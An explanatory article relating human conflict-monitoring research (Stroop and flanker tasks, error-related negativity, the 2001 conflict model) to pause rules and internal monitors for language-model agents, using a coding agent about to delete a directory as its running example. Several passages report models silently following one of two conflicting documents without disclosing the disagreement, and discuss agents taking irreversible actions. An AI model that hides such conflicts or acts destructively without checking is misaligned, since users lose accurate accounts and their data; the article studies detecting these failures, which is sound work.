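# When language models should pause and reconsider: what research on human conflict monitoring suggests

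## What a pause rule is, and the laboratory findings behind it

A pause rule says when a language model should stop and reconsider what it is about to write or do, and what should happen during the stop. For example, a user might ask a coding agent, a language model that works on software by running commands, to free disk space so that some tests can run. The agent finds a large directory called `data_old`, and its next command would permanently delete it. The directory may hold leftovers from an earlier build or the only copy of records that somebody still needs. The agent could run the command, look inside first, or ask the user. Stopping before every command would slow the work and teach the user to click through the warnings, but an agent that never stops will eventually delete something that mattered.

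People face the same problem, and psychologists have studied how they handle it since at least the 1930s. People slow down when two responses compete and after they make a mistake. Psychologists usually use the term cognitive control for the processes that keep behaviour on a goal despite habit or distraction. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) gives an influential account of how those processes come into play. Most of the evidence comes from tasks far simpler than managing files, in which each response takes about half a second and the experimenter always knows the right answer.

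### Two tasks and three findings

In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word and names the colour of its ink. On a typical difficult trial, the word RED appears in blue ink and the correct response is "blue", but literate adults read so automatically that the word brings "red" to mind. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, timed 100 students as they named the colours on sheets of 100. They took an average of 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares and 110.3 seconds for the ink of conflicting words, an increase of 74 percent. When a separate group of 70 students read the words and ignored the ink, conflicting ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, a difference Stroop judged unreliable. He told the students naming colours to correct every mistake, yet 59 percent of them left some uncorrected on the conflicting sheets, compared with 32 percent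 on the squares.

The flanker task uses distracting neighbours instead of the word. A person sees a row of arrows such as `<<><<` and presses the key for the direction of the middle one, here the right. This trial is incongruent because the outer arrows point left; in a congruent trial, all five point the same way. *Heart work after errors*, a study of cardiac effort after mistakes, gives typical figures from 47 people. They took 506 milliseconds on incongruent trials and were right 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 466 milliseconds and 96.9 percent on congruent trials. The incongruent trials were harder for them, since taking more care would have made them slower but more accurate, and they were less accurate.

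Psychologists use "conflict" here to mean that two responses a person cannot both give are active at the same time. This differs from a mismatch in what the person sees. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* (Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers, 2021) describes a flanker experiment that separates the two. Participants pressed left for S or M and right for P or H. The letters in SSMSS differ but call for the same key, while those in SSPSS call for different keys. Participants reported a stronger urge to make an error when the keys differed. They could see the letters, so they may have based their reports on what they saw. In later experiments, a conflicting arrow flashed too briefly for participants to see, and they still rated incongruent trials as more difficult.

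These group effects replicate well. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) notes that the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt of a large replication project, Many Labs 3. The same tasks are poor at measuring differences between people. When students were tested twice, three weeks apart, the amount by which flankers slowed each student ranked them only moderately consistently (0.40 in one sample and 0.57 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement). A student's slowing on the flanker task also correlated only weakly with the same student's slowing on the Stroop task (0.14, or about 0.25 after a correction for measurement error). So the tasks show how conflict affects people on average, but they give little support to the idea of one general faculty of control, with one signal, that an engineer could copy.

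When a person presses the wrong key, electrodes on the scalp pick up a small negative voltage change called the error-related negativity, or ERN. It begins at about the time of the press and peaks roughly a tenth of a second later. It most likely comes from the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is also active when responses conflict. The ERN appears even if nobody tells the person about the mistake. The 1993 paper *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* reported that it is larger when people strive for accuracy and smaller when they put speed first. The ERN replicates well, but findings built on it sometimes do not. FORRT's *Errors Are Aversive*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records a repeat study that found the ERN but did not find a significant correlation between it and a second response to errors, which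 was the original study's main result. Researchers still disagree about whether the ERN reflects error detection, conflict, an emotional reaction to the mistake, or something else.

People also tend to be slower on the trial after an error. *How to measure post-error slowing* (Pfister and Foerster, 2021) defines this slowing as the average response time on correct trials that follow an error, minus the average on correct trials that follow another correct trial. It was about 25 milliseconds in the two large datasets the paper reanalysed. People speed up slightly just before they err, so comparing the trial after an error with the trial before it also counts that speed-up, which raised the estimates to about 29 milliseconds in one dataset and 37 in the other. The slowing may not improve accuracy. Botvinick and colleagues describe accuracy as tending to rise after errors, but the 128 participants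 in *Differentiating electrophysiological indices of internal and external performance monitoring* got 84 percent of trials right after an error and 94 percent after a correct response.

### How a model writes, and how an agent acts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token with score z_i gets the probability exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A program picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop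 produces all of the model's output. Below, "continuation" means whatever the model would write or do next: a word, a step of reasoning, an answer or an action such as the deletion.

The losing candidates are easier to observe in a language model than in a person. A program can read the 0.07 on "Sydney" directly, while a psychologist has to infer the half-formed "red" from a delay or a voltage. The delay has no direct counterpart in a standard model, because the model does about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. To spend more computation on a hard question, the model has to generate more text or be run on the question again.

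Many current models write some of that extra text by default in a reasoning trace, which is the working a model produces before its answer, such as intermediate steps, attempts at alternatives and checks of earlier results. The same token loop generates the trace, and the model's later tokens depend on it. A trace may contain a line such as "wait, that can't be right", which amounts to a pause, but nothing in the loop ensures that the line appears where the mistake is.

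An agent combines a language model with a program that reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it and feeds the results back as new text. The command to delete `data_old` is only a string of tokens until that program executes it. The model or a reader can correct a wrong sentence in a draft later, but a wrong deletion has already changed the disk by the time the next token appears, and nothing the model writes afterward in the draft will restore the files.

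### Likely to be wrong, and costly if wrong

A continuation can be risky because it is likely to be wrong or because it would do serious harm if it were wrong, and a pause rule has to distinguish the two. Suppose the agent is about to write a code comment that has a 30 percent chance of containing a slip, which would take a minute to fix. The expected loss is 0.3 × 1 minute, or 18 seconds. Suppose the agent is also about to delete `data_old`, and there is a 1 percent chance that it holds live records, which would take 80 hours to rebuild. The expected loss is 0.01 × 80 hours, or 48 minutes. A rule based only on uncertainty would make the agent pause before writing the comment but not before the deletion.

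The laboratory tasks mostly hide this difference. One wrong key press in a flanker task does about as much harm as any other, which is almost none, so the number of errors is a fair measure of the damage. Some evidence suggests that the brain's response to errors also depends on the stakes. A 2005 study found larger ERNs when an error meant losing a larger reward and when somebody was evaluating the participants. *Revisiting the link between error significance and the error-related negativity* describes a plan to test whether those findings replicate across several laboratories, with at least 126 participants for each of the two experiments. Even if they do, the ERN is a response to mistakes people have already made, and the agent needs to estimate the damage before it acts.

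### Scoring a warning

Any signal that triggers a pause will sometimes miss an error and sometimes trigger a pause when there is none. In signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for scoring such decisions, a warning is a hit if there is an error and a false alarm if there is none. Suppose 100 of 1,000 continuations are wrong, and a signal rises with the chance of error. The designer can let the warning fire only at high values of the signal or also at moderate ones. The counts below are invented for illustration.

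| Threshold for the warning | Hits (of 100 wrong) | False alarms (of 900 correct) | Share of warnings that are hits | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 90 | 44% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Low | 90 | 270 | 25% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

Sensitivity, d', measures how well the warning separates errors from correct steps. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations. With the high threshold, d' is z(0.70) − z(0.10), or 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80. The criterion, c, measures how readily the warning fires and equals −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A positive value means a bias against firing, and a negative value means a bias toward firing. The two rows of the table have the same d' because they use the same signal. Lowering the threshold caught 20 more errors but caused 180 more interruptions,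 and it did not make the detector any better at separating errors from correct steps.

Another common measure, the AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong continuation has a higher signal value than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. If the signal's values for wrong and for correct continuations follow two normal curves of equal width, a d' of 1.81 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90.

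A rule with a score of 0.90 can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 continuations are wrong, and that the high threshold still has a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The warning now fires 106 times, and only 7 of those warnings are hits, yet d' and the AUROC do not change. All of these measures also count each missed error once, whether it spoiled a comment or destroyed the records, so they reflect only the first sense of risk.

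### What a pause rule has to settle

Under one possible rule for the agent, the program holds back any command that deletes files the agent did not create, or that contains a token to which the model gave a probability below 0.5. The model then lists the directory's contents and when each item was last changed, and writes at most 500 tokens about whether anything still depends on them. If it finds a dependency, or cannot tell, it asks the user. Otherwise the program runs the command.

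That short rule already contains five choices. It uses two signals: the kind of command, which bears on the potential harm, and the token probability, which bears on the chance of a mistake. It sets a threshold of 0.5, which fixes the tradeoff between hits and false alarms. It limits the pause to 500 tokens. It specifies a response, gathering facts from the disk and perhaps involving a person; merely asking the model whether it is sure would be a different response and might work less well. Finally, it places the pause after the model writes the command but before the command runs. Copying the human pattern directly would do the most harm in this last choice, because the ERN and post-error slowing both come after the response. In a flanker task, that still leaves hundreds of trials in which to adjust, but a pause after the command runs would come too late to protect `data_old`.

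Psychology is useful here because its theories of control ran into the same design problem. Botvinick and colleagues objected that earlier theories described what control does but not what triggers it, as if a little person in the head "just knows" when to step in. Instructing a model to think carefully whenever care is needed leaves the same thing unexplained. Botvinick and colleagues posed three questions that any complete theory should answer.

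1. On what basis does the system recruit control? People often cannot tell in advance that a task will need it. In the Stroop task, interference is greatest on the first one or two trials of a block, as if the attempt itself revealed the difficulty.
2. How does the system adjust control once it is engaged? Slowing after errors is one sign of adjustment. Another is that conflicting words interfere less when they are frequent than when they are rare. Interference also shrinks right after a conflicting trial, and Questienne and colleagues report that it still does so when experimenters rule out simpler causes such as repeated stimuli, though those causes contribute too.
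3. How does the system withdraw control? Practice makes it less necessary: Stroop found that several days of training on conflicting words cut naming time by 34 percent. Something has to gauge how fast control can relax without letting the errors back in.

In a pause rule, recruitment depends on the signal that triggers a pause and the threshold it must reach. Adjustment covers the length of the pause and any change in the threshold during the work, for instance after the agent has made a mistake in the same project. Withdrawal, which is easy to forget, means no longer pausing where a pause isn't needed. If a user has approved the deletion of the same build directory fifty times, pausing again wastes that user's attention, but those approvals don't justify relaxing the rule for all deletions.

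Botvinick and colleagues proposed that conflict itself can signal when to recruit control. If control exists partly to keep incompatible processes from interfering with one another, then interference is a sign of too little control. They point out that Soar, a problem-solving architecture described in 1987, already worked on a similar principle. Soar starts deliberate problem solving when it reaches an impasse, such as when it selects two incompatible steps at once. Botvinick and colleagues add a monitor, which they tie to the ACC, that measures the amount of conflict and sends that measurement to the processes that exert control.

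## Measuring competition between possible continuations

To test whether conflict could work as a signal, Botvinick and colleagues added their monitor to neural networks that other researchers had built to imitate people in laboratory tasks. The monitor expresses the competition between possible responses as a number. A designer can calculate a similar number from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens, but those probabilities leave out part of what the original monitor measured.

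### The 2001 model

The Stroop network consists of units, each with an activity level, that excite or inhibit one another through weighted connections. One group of input units represents ink colours and another represents words, and both feed a response layer with one unit for each possible answer. Two task units, one for naming colours and one for reading words, strengthen the pathway for the instructed task.

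1. The program switches on the colour-naming task unit and holds down the response units so that the network cannot answer early.
2. It switches on the inputs for blue ink and for the word RED, then releases the response units.
3. Activity spreads along both pathways. The word pathway has the stronger connections, because people have practised reading far more than naming colours. In Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a software version of the network, the connections to the response layer have a strength of 2.5 for words and 1.5 for colours.
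4. The task unit boosts the colour pathway, so "blue" gains on "red". The two response units inhibit each other until one of them wins.
5. At every step, the added conflict unit measures how active the two responses are together.

For that measurement, Botvinick and colleagues borrowed a formula called Hopfield energy from a 1982 theory of neural networks:

E = −Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j w_ij

Here a_i is the activity of response unit i, and w_ij is the weight of the connection between units i and j. Rival responses inhibit each other, so their weights are negative, and the minus sign in the formula makes the total positive. *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, 2007) simplified the formula by setting every weight between rivals to −1 and counting each pair once. With two responses, conflict is then a_1 × a_2, which is zero whenever either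 response is inactive.

Botvinick and colleagues chose this formula partly because it meets three criteria that the psychologist Berlyne proposed around 1960. Conflict should increase with the absolute activation of the competing responses, increase with their number, and be greatest when they are equally active. Berlyne's measure multiplied the average activation of the responses by their entropy, which describes how evenly probability is spread over a set of options. Entropy equals −Σ p_i log₂ p_i and is measured in bits. One certain option gives 0 bits, two equally likely options give 1, and four give 2. Botvinick and colleagues avoided Berlyne's measure because it needs an extra assumption about how activations turn into probabilities. The table below uses the simplest such assumption, that each response's probability is its activation divided by the total.

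| Activations of two responses | Product | Entropy (bits) | Entropy × average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When total activation stays at 1, all three measures are higher for an even split than for an uneven one. When both responses' activations rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the product and Berlyne's measure increase, but entropy stays at 1 bit.

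In the Stroop simulation, energy was higher on incongruent trials than on congruent or neutral ones, and it peaked even higher when the colour-naming unit was weaker. A high value therefore indicates that control is too weak for the task. Botvinick and colleagues report a brain-scanning experiment that fits this reading. Incongruent trials produced more activity in the ACC when they were rare than when they were frequent, and people had less reason to stay focused on the ink when such trials were rare.

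The rest of the model feeds the measurement back into control. After each trial, a control value C changes according to

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

E(t) is the total conflict over trial t, α and β convert it to the scale of the control value C, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. In the flanker version, C is the input to the centre of an attention layer, and the left and right sides split the rest of a fixed total of 3 equally. The published settings are λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. Suppose C is 1.5 and a hard trial produces a conflict of 0.32 (an invented figure). The new value is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.32 + 1.08), or about 2.0. The input to each side falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the flankers have less influence on the next trial. If that trial is easy, with a conflict of 0.05, C falls to about 1.65.

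With different settings, this loop reproduced three human findings. Flankers distract people less after an incongruent trial, and conflicting words interfere less when they appear often. People also slow down after errors, which tend to produce a burst of conflict just after the response. λ was 0.5 for the flanker result and 0.95 for the frequency effect, which builds up over many trials.

To copy the loop for an agent, a designer would have to apply the adjustment to the command that caused the conflict instead of waiting until the next trial. Conflict made the network more hesitant in the simulation of errors, but in the other two simulations it sharpened the focus on the ink or the central letter. An agent could likewise respond to conflict by rereading its instructions instead of deliberating for longer.

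### From activations to token probabilities

The candidates for a model's next token resemble the units in the response layer, and token entropy applies the entropy formula to their probabilities. The softmax step, however, removes the absolute level of support. Adding 4 to every token's score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(4), so the probabilities stay the same. Two tokens can therefore each have a probability of 50 percent whether their support is strong or weak. Token entropy still rises with the number of competing tokens and with how evenly matched they are, but it no longer meets Berlyne's criterion that conflict should rise with absolute activation.

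Replacing entropy with Hopfield energy does not recover the lost information. Two probabilities that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25, so the 0.81 in the table cannot occur. The raw scores are not a reliable substitute either, because standard training uses them only to compute the probabilities and so does not fix what a high score means by itself.

Token entropy can be 1 bit both when a file strongly supports one date and the model's memory strongly supports another, and when the agent has no good evidence for either date. Knowing which situation it is in would help the agent decide what to do during a pause. It should compare the two sources in the first case and look for evidence in the second.

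Entropy also fails in simpler ways. Suppose the agent is describing its plan and gives "delete" and "remove" a probability of 50 percent each. The entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, even though the choice doesn't affect the plan. Now suppose the agent gives a wrong word a probability of 98 percent and the correct word 2 percent. The entropy is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14 bits. A threshold low enough to catch the wrong word would also stop the agent at many harmless choices of wording.

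In the human theory, too, a choice between acceptable options counts as conflict. Botvinick and colleagues tested a word-completion network that, given the letters FI and two blanks, activates FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE together. Its energy stays high for longer than when it receives a whole word. The ACC is likewise more active when people think of a verb to go with a noun than when they repeat the noun, even though many verbs would be acceptable. It is more active still when no single verb dominates. After people had practised the same nouns several times, researchers could no longer detect the extra activity.

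The 98 percent case is harder to fix because there really is little competition. The entropy would be the same if the favoured word were correct, so a measure of competition cannot show whether the model is right or wrong. Similarly, if nothing in the coding agent's context suggests that anyone needs `data_old`, the agent may assign little probability to anything other than deleting the directory.

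Entropy can also rise without two answers competing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that an instruction-trained model's output entropy increased when its text departed from the topic it had planned. That might also be a good moment to pause, but the agent would need to return to the question rather than weigh two options.

One remedy for the problem with "delete" and "remove" is to group continuations by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues described a method for this, called semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. A program asks a model the same question several times, using random sampling so that the answers can vary. A language model then groups answers that imply each other, and the program calculates entropy over the groups. If five of ten answers propose deleting `data_old` and five propose removing it, all ten belong to one group and the semantic entropy is 0 bits. If five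 propose deleting it and five propose moving it to an archive, there are two groups and the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

The method requires more computation than reading token probabilities, since ten answers take ten runs and up to 45 pairwise comparisons. An agent would also need to group commands by their effects, because two commands that differ by a single character can delete different files. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero.

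In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models two documents that supported incompatible answers. Their results suggest that a model can process the disagreement and still follow one document without mentioning the other, even when prompted to disclose conflicts. If every sampled answer follows the same document, grouping the answers by meaning will not reveal the conflict.

### Does conflict drive control in people?

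Much of the behavioural evidence for the feedback loop comes from the congruency sequence effect, in which people suffer less interference just after an incongruent trial. Simple repetition can produce the same pattern. A flanker task with left and right arrows has only two incongruent displays, so an incongruent trial that follows another incongruent trial shows the identical display half the time, which makes it easy, while one that follows a congruent trial never repeats the previous display. People could therefore do better on the second of two incongruent trials even if nothing in the brain monitored conflict.

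The psychologist James Schmidt, a critic of the theory, has argued that learned associations explain much of the remaining effect. Suppose a Stroop experiment uses four colours and half of the trials are congruent. The word RED then appears in red ink half the time and in each of the other colours a sixth of the time, so the word helps predict the ink colour. People may rely on that prediction more right after a trial where it was correct.

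Defenders of the theory have responded with experiments that alternate between two separate sets of stimuli, so that nothing repeats from one trial to the next and no word predicts a colour. The effect often survives. Schmidt has replied that people may also learn the rhythm of a task and prepare to respond at about the speed of the previous trial. The experiments support the claim that something carries over between trials better than they support the claim that conflict causes the carryover.

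The original model also does not reproduce a pattern that Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels reported in 2003. Half of their trials were congruent, but some words appeared mostly in their own colour and others mostly in a different one. Interference was larger for the mostly congruent words. Blais and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated lists through a version of the 2001 model, in which one control value governs the whole colour pathway. Conflicting ink slowed the network by nearly the same amount for both types of word, 164.2 processing cycles for the mostly congruent ones and 163.5 for the mostly incongruent ones. When they let conflict adjust control separately for each colour, the slowdowns were 191.5 and 161.3 cycles.

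The repair matters for withdrawing control from an agent because separate control values for different directories or kinds of action would let the agent stop pausing over a familiar build directory without relaxing the rule for `data_old`. The repaired model does not refute Schmidt, though. If a word usually appears in one particular colour other than the one it names, people can learn the answer from the word without relying on conflict.

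Evidence from brain injury is more damaging to the theory's claim about anatomy. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) related Stroop scores to the location of brain damage in 176 patients. If the ACC detects the conflict that triggers control, patients with damage there should do worse. Performance depended on left lateral frontal areas, and the analysis found no evidence that it depended on the ACC. In a statistical comparison where lower scores are better, a model using the lateral areas scored 6.37, one using the ACC scored 12.16, and one using both scored 13.27. The same method found that the ACC region mattered for another test, in which people list words that begin with S, which makes it less likely that the study had too few patients with ACC damage to detect an effect on Stroop scores.

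Smaller studies have given mixed results. In one study of 15 patients who had ACC surgery, those with larger lesions performed worse on the Stroop task. A defender of the theory could also object that an overall Stroop score does not measure adjustments from one trial to the next. Cipolotti and colleagues reply that the theory predicts worse overall performance whether the ACC applies control or adjusts it.

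A designer can calculate conflict without knowing where, or whether, the brain does so. But another objection does apply to language models. Cipolotti and colleagues argue that conflict can't be defined independently of the whole system, including the controller that the conflict detector is supposed to inform. For example, "delete" and "remove" compete as words but can express the same plan, so a program needs some account of the agent's goal to determine which comparison matters.

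### Stroop tests on models

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the congruency sequence effect in 13 models that accept images and text. Each image showed two colour words in coloured ink, and the model had to name both inks in order. Hu measured the log probability the model gave the correct second colour. When the second word was incongruent, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct colour a higher probability after an incongruent first word than after a congruent one. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, answered every item correctly, and Hu suspects the task was too easy for it to show the effect.

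The two words never shared a colour in ink or meaning, which rules out the repetition that confounds simple flanker experiments. The models' weights also stay fixed during the test, so the models cannot gradually learn associations as a person can over hundreds of trials. Hu acknowledges that the effect could also arise because a conflicting first word makes it clearer to the model that its task is to name the ink.

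Hu also found a group of internal features in layers 24 and 25 of one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, that were more active for an incongruent word when the previous word was also incongruent. Setting these features to zero raised the error rate on incongruent second words from 17.5 to 59.2 percent after a congruent first word and from 2.5 to 20.8 percent after an incongruent one. Errors on congruent second words barely changed. The features help the model deal with conflict, but they behave more like control than like a conflict monitor, because in the 2001 model an incongruent trial leaves control higher and conflict lower on the next trial. Hu found that the features are also active in many other contexts and have no clear interpretation.

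*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on images with up to 40 words. According to the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o correctly named the ink color of mismatched words 91 percent of the time in lists of five, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24 percent at 40. People stay at around 95 percent even in tests that last up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

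Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that the models were almost perfect when strings of X's replaced the words. They therefore did not simply lose their place or fail to see the colours. Patel and colleagues blame the transformer, the network design behind these models, which has no explicit mechanism for executive control. Patel also told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, so the failure may reflect how developers trained these models as much as how they built them.

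In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only "slight" improvements, according to TechRadar. The test predates the models released in 2026, so it doesn't show whether the newest models still fail. GPT-5 could already solve the task perfectly when it wrote and ran code to identify the colours. Patel considers this avoiding the test, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure attention. But for an agent doing real work, running code is a good response to conflict. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) links extra computation more generally to better results on such tasks.

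The models did worst on lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, where their accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. In the 2001 model, a similar effect of frequency in people results from relaxed control. The cause may be simpler in language models. When the ink matches the word, the correct answer is the word itself, and the model may continue that pattern from its own earlier answers.

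Accuracy alone does not show whether a conflict signal would have caught these failures. If a model wrote "red" with 55 percent probability and gave the correct "blue" 45 percent, token entropy would have been high enough to trigger a pause. If it wrote "red" with 98 percent probability, entropy would have been too low to provide much warning.

### Reading conflict from a model's activations

Competition between continuations may not show up in a model's final probabilities but still be measurable in its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers) on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish prompts whose documents conflicted from prompts whose documents agreed. For most of the six kinds of conflict, the probes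 reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers.

The model made poor use of this information. When documents described different things that shared a name, the first document accounted for 69 percent of the influence on the answer, even though these prompts averaged about three documents. Yang and colleagues then shifted the model's activations so that it would use the documents more evenly. Accuracy on questions about conflicting dates rose from 19.5 to 38.7 percent, which suggests that the imbalance had caused some of the errors.

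These probes detect a mismatch in the model's input, which is different from competition between possible continuations. As in the flanker experiment with letters, a mismatch doesn't always call for two different responses. For example, two documents may disagree about a date that the answer doesn't depend on.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring competition between answers. They gave models a false claim, such as that New York is the capital of France, and then asked for the capital. As a model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run that was supposed to describe some unnamed thing. If the description mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as active at that point. Averaging over layers gave each answer a strength s between 0 and 1, and they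 scored conflict as

c = s₁ × s₂ × (1 − |s₁ − s₂|)

Two continuations with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.018, two with strengths of 0.5 score 0.25, and two with strengths of 0.9 score 0.81. Unlike token entropy, this score distinguishes two strong competing continuations from two moderate ones.

Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions about how to resolve a conflict more closely when the conflict was higher. When the prompt gave priority to the user's claim, the model adopted the claim in 39 percent of low-conflict cases and 53 percent of high-conflict cases. When the prompt gave priority to the model's own knowledge, it adopted the claim in 11 percent of low-conflict cases and 7 percent of high-conflict cases. If high conflict only meant confusion, both rates should move toward 50 percent, but the second moved away from it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues conclude only that models may track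 internal conflict and use it to regulate their behaviour. Their method requires the two candidate answers in advance, and it is too slow to trigger pauses in a working agent because it needs hundreds of insertions at each position in the text.

Probes need much less computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such probes for LLaMA-3-8B, and *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trains one to check for conflict at every token of a reasoning trace. Tokens with conflict are so rare in long traces that the researchers had to give them extra weight in training. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to predict "no conflict" everywhere. False alarms are also a serious problem in use because conflict is so rare.

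When documents conflict, a probe can also show which one a model's answer follows. Assefa and Cho found a pattern of activations in Qwen 0.8B that tracks this choice, and changing the pattern changed the choice. The signal for whether the model would disclose the disagreement was weaker and appeared in later layers. They recommend using the stronger signal to detect when a model has chosen a document without mentioning the conflict, then prompting and steering the model to mention it.

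The best layer to monitor may depend on the source of the conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examined inconsistent facts that models had learned in training and found that these conflicts often arise and end in the final layers. A probe in the middle of the network could miss them. The paper's interventions also worked much less well on facts about real entities than on synthetic ones, so a designer who trains a probe on invented conflicts should test it again on the documents and commands the agent will handle.

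## Detecting an error after it has been produced

People often notice a mistake only after making it. Someone who has pressed the wrong key can no longer prevent the error, but a program can check an agent's finished command, such as one to delete `data_old`, before running it. The check needs some sign that the command is wrong, and that sign has to come from the agent, which has just chosen the command as the best one available.

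### Conflict that comes after the response

In *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (2004), Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen used the flanker network from the 2001 model to show how a system could detect its own mistake without being told the right answer. The network receives three letters, such as SHS, and should give the response for the middle one.

1. Random noise sometimes pushes the wrong response unit over its threshold before the network has finished processing the letters, and the network makes an error.
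2. The network keeps receiving the letters, and its attention keeps narrowing onto the middle one.
3. The correct response unit becomes more active while the wrong one is still active.
4. Conflict, which is again the product of the two activities, rises sharply.

After a correct response, further processing only strengthens that response, so conflict fades. In the simulation, conflict on correct trials came almost entirely before the response, while the extra conflict on error trials peaked 80 milliseconds after it, close to the timing of the error-related negativity (ERN).

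The model also explains a result that critics had cited against the conflict theory. The ERN is larger after errors on easy congruent trials than after errors on incongruent ones, although incongruent trials involve more conflict overall. In the network, nothing in a congruent stimulus such as HHH supports the wrong response, so the correct unit recovers quickly after an error and conflicts strongly with the response just given.

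That result limits which errors the signal can detect. The signal is strongest when the system had the information to respond correctly but acted too soon. If full processing still favours the wrong response, the correct unit never becomes active enough for the error to be detected. An agent might notice this way that it had typed the wrong directory name, but it would not notice a mistake about `data_old` if it had seen nothing to suggest that anyone needs it.

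Yeung and colleagues then built a simple detector that signals an error whenever conflict after the response exceeds a threshold. With the network set to favour accuracy, one threshold caught 75 percent of errors and gave false alarms on 4.5 percent of correct trials. Because errors were rare, only 62 percent of the warnings were right. In 1,000 trials, the detector caught 68 of 90 errors and gave false alarms on 41 of 910 correct responses. Much of the inaccuracy came from conflict left over from the original choice. When the detector waited six processing cycles, or about a tenth of a second of simulated time, before measuring conflict, it caught 95 percent of errors, and fewer than 3 percent of its warnings were false.

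People perform about as well. In experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, participants reported 80 to 95 percent of their errors when they had enough time, and 7 to 9 percent of their reports were false. As Yeung and colleagues acknowledge, similar scores do not prove that people use the same method. But Rabbitt's other findings suggest that detection depends on continued processing. In one study, young adults reported 79 percent of their errors when they had a second before the next item, but only 56 percent when they had 150 milliseconds. They also corrected errors in about 250 milliseconds but took about 700 to report them, which would fit if the right response builds up by itself and explicit detection comes later.

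A language model does not keep processing a choice in this way. Once a program has added "Sydney" to the text, the model predicts what follows it, without updating the probabilities it gave "Sydney" and "Canberra". Waiting a tenth of a second would therefore not help, and any further processing has to come from generating more text or running the model again.

### What the ERN reflects

The most common alternative to the conflict account of the ERN is that the brain compares the response it made with the response it intended, and that the ERN signals a mismatch. Yeung and colleagues object that the ERN begins while the wrong response is still more active than the correct one, so a comparison at that moment should find no mismatch. Another theory treats the ERN as a learning signal, and a third treats it as an emotional reaction. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*,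 a 2023 review, reports that some studies support the conflict account while others complicate it.

Brain injuries offer a more direct test. In 2002, Swick and Turken described a patient with damage to the left ACC who had a reduced ERN and corrected fewer errors than people without such damage. Both findings fit the idea that a monitor in the ACC helps people recover from mistakes. But the patient's brain response to conflicting Stroop words, measured before the answer, was larger than normal. That is hard to explain if one conflict monitor produces both responses, though all of these results come from a single patient.

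Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, studied seven patients with damage to the front part of the ACC and nearby tissue. The patients' rapid brain response to errors was impaired, but they could still say aloud when they had made one. This suggests that people can consciously detect an error without an intact rapid response.

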